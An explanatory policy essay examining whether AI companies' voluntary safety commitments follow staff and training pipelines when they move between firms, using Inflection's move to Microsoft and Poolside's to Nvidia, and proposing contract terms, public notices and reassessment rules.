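1. Find what the sending firm promised, and save a dated copy. Companies revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies*, a page kept by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The version in force on the day of the deal is the one to read.
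2. Read whom the promise names and which models it covers. It may mention affiliates, licensees or successors, but usually names only the company.
3. See whether the receiving firm has made an equal promise. Two firms can sign the same text and still differ in what they do about it.
4. Check whether anyone remains to carry it out.

### What Inflection promised

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments on testing, securing and reporting on their models. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists Inflection and Microsoft among the seven. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), published the same day, Inflection AI confirmed that it had joined and promised a paper on the safety of its systems.

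Three months later, Inflection AI published more specific rules in *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023). The policy gave an in-house safety team the power to delay a launch or scrap a feature, and barred any model that failed the company's tests. The team monitored the live service around the clock. The company's chief executive and its lawyers reviewed all training data. Inflection also promised to publish safety documentation with each new model, and to open its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, to the public by the end of 2023.

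These rules depended on particular people. Suleyman, the chief executive who reviewed the data, left for Microsoft in March 2024 with nearly all the staff. It is unclear how many of the safety team went too. If only two people stayed at Inflection, as Haekens writes, the company could not have kept someone on call day and night until it hired again.

Nine weeks after the move, Inflection signed a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that reproduces the text, lists Inflection and Microsoft as signatories. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK government also announced that the companies would not develop or deploy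 a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

The Seoul text concerns "frontier AI models and systems", so Inflection, which was giving up large models, had almost nothing to do after signing except write the framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories that had not published one in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Losing its staff is only one possible reason, since five other signatories had not published a framework either, including Mistral and Zhipu, which were still building models.

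Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text covers a signatory's licensees, its successors or the firm that later employs its staff.

### How Inflection scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations, and searched documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest. A company scored zero on a question if they found no public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose the point.

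Inflection scored 11 out of 30, or 36.7%, against an average of 53.3%. None of the other six original signatories scored below 66.7%.

Even a score of 11 points probably overstates Inflection's performance in late 2024. It received four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images automatically, because its main models produced neither. Another five are based on documents from 2023. The last two are for joining a government-run consortium, which earned all 16 companies a point, and for publishing examples of what its Pi 3.0 model could do.

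One of the five points based on old documents is for empowering a trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Inflection got the point for its October 2023 policy, although nearly all its staff had left nine months before the study's cut-off date. The study measures what companies have published, so a policy still counts unless the company has withdrawn it.

The table compares Inflection's promises with the evidence that it kept them after the deal. "The study" is the one by Wang and colleagues.

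| Promise | Evidence after March 2024 |
|---|---|
| A safety team that can block a launch | None; the study relied on the 2023 policy |
| A public bug bounty by the end of 2023 | None; the study credited an earlier closed pilot |
| A technical safety paper | The study found no published safety evaluations |
| Safety documentation with each new model | Examples of Pi 3.0's abilities, but no safety test results |
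| A framework on severe risks by February 2025 | None by December 2025 |

The transfer can't explain every gap, because the deadline for the public bug bounty passed almost three months before Microsoft hired anyone. But Inflection seems to have stopped answering questions about its promises. Wang and colleagues note that when the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, only Inflection did not reply.

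### Whether Microsoft's promises took their place

Microsoft had signed the same White House text on the same day, so Inflection's staff moved from one signatory to another. Microsoft also signed at Seoul and, unlike Inflection, later published the framework. In the study it scored 22 out of 30, twice Inflection's score. For example, it had described controls on access to its AI technology, while Inflection scored nothing for protecting model weights.

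On paper, then, the staff came under stronger promises in almost every respect. The exception is the safety team's power over launches, the only one of Inflection's 11 points that Microsoft did not also earn. The researchers found that Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but they found no evidence that the company gave its trust and safety team this power. Microsoft may give the team that power without saying so publicly.

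Microsoft's score is also weak evidence about the people who moved, because the researchers judged each company mainly on its flagship model. For Microsoft that was Phi-4, one of its small models, while Suleyman's group was running the Copilot assistant at the time.

The White House commitments may not cover the models this group went on to build. The July 2023 text applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 is well ahead of GPT-4, so the text covers it if "current" means July 2023, but not if it means the day of release, because OpenAI's newest models are better. Inflection described its own last large model as close to GPT-4, so the text did not cover that model on either reading.

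The commitments may also have partly expired. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and California's law has covered some of those issues since January 2026. The White House didn't set up a way to monitor the commitments, so nobody has the job of deciding whether they still apply.

### From Poolside to Nvidia

Poolside had promised much less than Inflection. It is on neither the White House list nor the original Seoul list, and it does not appear to have published a framework on severe risks.

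The documents Poolside does publish mostly put duties on users. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* lets the company suspend anyone who breaks its rules, but Poolside can only cut off customers of its own service, not people running a downloaded copy of a model. The model card for *Laguna S 2.1-base* makes users responsible for checking that the model suits their purpose, and advises anyone who bypasses its safeguards to add equivalent ones.

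Nvidia has promised more. It joined the White House commitments in September 2023, when the government changed them to cover models more powerful than each signatory's own best. A larger Nemotron model should therefore count even if it is less powerful than the leading models. Nvidia scored 15 out of 30 in the study. It got credit for testing its models for weaknesses internally and with outsiders, but none for protecting model weights.

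Nvidia also has a written procedure for approving models, described in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). Staff score each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score counts. If that score is 5, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment, but if it is 4, the head of the business unit can approve it. A model with a wide variety of "undefined" capabilities scores 5 for capabilities, while one with a wide variety of "distinct" capabilities scores 4, so the choice of word could determine whether anyone outside the business unit has to agree.

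In the detailed assessment, staff score each hazard out of 64 by multiplying ratings for its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to observe or predict. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts. The formula doesn't include the number of people harmed. The scores are also less exact than they look. In Nvidia's example, disinformation has a risk score of 49, but the published values can't produce that number (the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64).

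A bigger problem is that Nvidia wrote the policy for a company that was not building frontier models. Simkin and colleagues say so, and define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. The open-weight model that Nvidia plans to build with Poolside's pipeline could only match its rivals, in which case it would not meet the definition. It could still score 5 because its capabilities are undefined, so the committee's role may depend more on the scoring table than on the definition.

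Nvidia first assesses a model at the design stage and reassesses it when, for example, someone significantly modifies a component. If the score rises, the stricter approval rules apply before release. The policy's examples of reasons to reassess do not include the arrival of a new team. Some of the policy's protections also work poorly for open-weight models. Nvidia can lower a model's score from 5 to 4 by technically restricting its use, but people who download the weights can often remove such restrictions.

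Nvidia's existing page for Poolside's Laguna XS 2.1 gives little reassurance, because it describes repeated testing as essential but lists the model's testing data as "Undisclosed". However, Nvidia was only hosting that model and may publish more about models it trains itself.

Poolside's staff have still moved from a company with no published approval process to a company with one, which is an improvement if Nvidia follows it. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Microsoft's policy, and not Nvidia's, among those with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection.

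### Do staff bring safety practices with them?

Much of safety work is unwritten know-how, such as which attacks tend to make a chatbot give dangerous advice. A safety team that moves intact might keep its methods, as the inventors in the bankruptcy research seem to have done.

Anthropic is a well-known example of people taking their priorities to a new company. Its founders came from OpenAI, and in 2023 the company published one of the first detailed policies linking a model's capabilities to the protections it needs. But engineers who join Nvidia, unlike founders, don't decide what their company rewards.

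Character.AI's history supports the opposite view, that the employer matters more. Google's safety policies had stopped the founders from releasing an earlier chatbot, and those policies did not apply at their start-up. But this is weak evidence that an employer's incentives change people's behaviour, because the founders had wanted to release a chatbot all along.

In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The gap fits the view that the employer matters, but the six are also among the largest AI developers and can pay more people to write public documents. The study did not follow individual employees, so it can't separate their influence from the company's.

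A written policy may not restrain an employer much either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers, concludes that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

All of this evidence is indirect, but it most plausibly suggests that staff bring methods for finding dangers, while the employer decides whether those dangers stop a launch. It is therefore worth checking whether anyone from the old safety team has authority over releases at the new firm. Job titles and the names on safety reports may show this. The check needs repeating because a third of the safety staff will leave within a year if they leave as often as the acquired workers in Kim's study.

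### Writing promises that follow the capability

Wang and colleagues recommend that promises state exactly what counts as keeping them, suit the company's role, and let the public check the result, for instance through a report six months later. They praise a page on which Anthropic matches its commitments to its actions, and Anthropic was still updating a page of this kind in July 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, with a median of about 18%, and found that they are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word.

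None of these recommendations is specifically about transfers, but four kinds of term could fill that gap. The suggested wording and numbers are illustrations, not existing proposals.

**Safety conditions in licences.** The undefined "safety guardrails" in OpenAI's licence to Microsoft would be hard to enforce. A clearer clause would name the tests: "The licensee will not use this pipeline for a training run above 10²⁵ operations until it has completed the tests in Annex A and sent the results to the named assessor."

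The start-up could sue over a breach, but it has little reason to once its engineers have moved and its investors have the money. The contract could instead let the assessor enforce the clause. English law has allowed this since 1999, and American courts generally allow it if the contract is clear. The two companies might later agree to drop the clause, so the contract should require the assessor's consent to any change. A receiving firm could also avoid the clause by hiring the team without licensing the software, then having them rebuild it.

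The condition would probably lower the start-up's fee. A 1% reduction in Poolside's fee would have cost its investors $60 million, and a company with only weeks of cash left might lose the deal. Workers would lose little unless their bonuses depended on a launch that the tests delayed.

**Promises that cover licensees and successors.** A start-up could promise not to license its pipeline or weights to any firm that lacks equally strict public commitments, and not to release such a firm from legal claims over hiring its staff. The second promise matters because a firm that hires the staff may want a release even if it takes no licence.

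METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that California's law makes the commitments in a large developer's framework legally binding, so the state could enforce a promise placed there. Most start-ups are too small for that rule to apply. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, but a start-up that openly changes its policy before a deal may not have misled anyone. Inflection is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, but normally only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose, and Inflection's shareholders received Microsoft's money.

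The easiest way to avoid such a promise is to delete it just before signing the deal. Requiring 90 days' notice of any weakening would prevent that, but a start-up that is running out of money may not have 90 days. An exception for companies in financial trouble would help, though many sellers could claim it. Workers could lose job offers if the promise deterred a buyer. The promise should never stop an individual from resigning and joining a rival, a restriction that is generally unenforceable in California.

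**Public notice when a team or pipeline moves.** A receiving firm could publish a notice within 30 days of licensing a training pipeline, or of hiring ten model builders from one company within three months. The notice would list the technology and the number of people in each role. The EU's register of deals by large platforms provides similar information, but more slowly.

A firm could make this promise voluntarily, but only a law would bind firms that prefer secrecy. New York's new office for frontier developers could receive the notices if legislators gave it that power. The ten-person rule would have required a notice for Microsoft's hiring from Inflection, but not for Meta's seven recruits from OpenAI. A lower threshold would cover more group hiring but also more ordinary recruitment. Firms could stay under any threshold by spreading out start dates, so the count should use the dates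 people accepted their offers.

Early publicity could drive away a start-up's customers while it is still deciding what to do next. Workers risk losing privacy, especially in small teams, so the notice should combine rare roles and leave out names. It should not need the old employer's approval, because the employer could use it to hold people back.

The receiving firm could add the arrival of a team or pipeline to its list of significant changes and repeat its risk assessment before the first large training run. Nvidia's policy already comes close to this. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers smaller firms still behind the frontier a draft policy that starts with cheap, preliminary tests.

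The firm's own safety committee would be the first to enforce the rule, and California could also enforce it if a large developer included the rule in its framework. A firm might avoid the rule by calling the run an experiment or by adding the new methods to a run already in progress. Counting all connected runs together would make that harder.

Even a short assessment could take staff away from building the product at a start-up that hires a few people from a rival, so the rule should apply only above a set amount of computing power. New recruits might start their main project later, but they would be well placed to help with the tests.

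For a large firm, the timing of the assessment affects its cost more than the testing does. Ten evaluators earning $500,000 a year cost about $190,000 for two weeks' work. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for the same two weeks, at $3 per chip per hour, costs about $10 million. The firm can avoid most of the idle-chip cost by running the assessment while its engineers are still adapting the pipeline to the new cluster.
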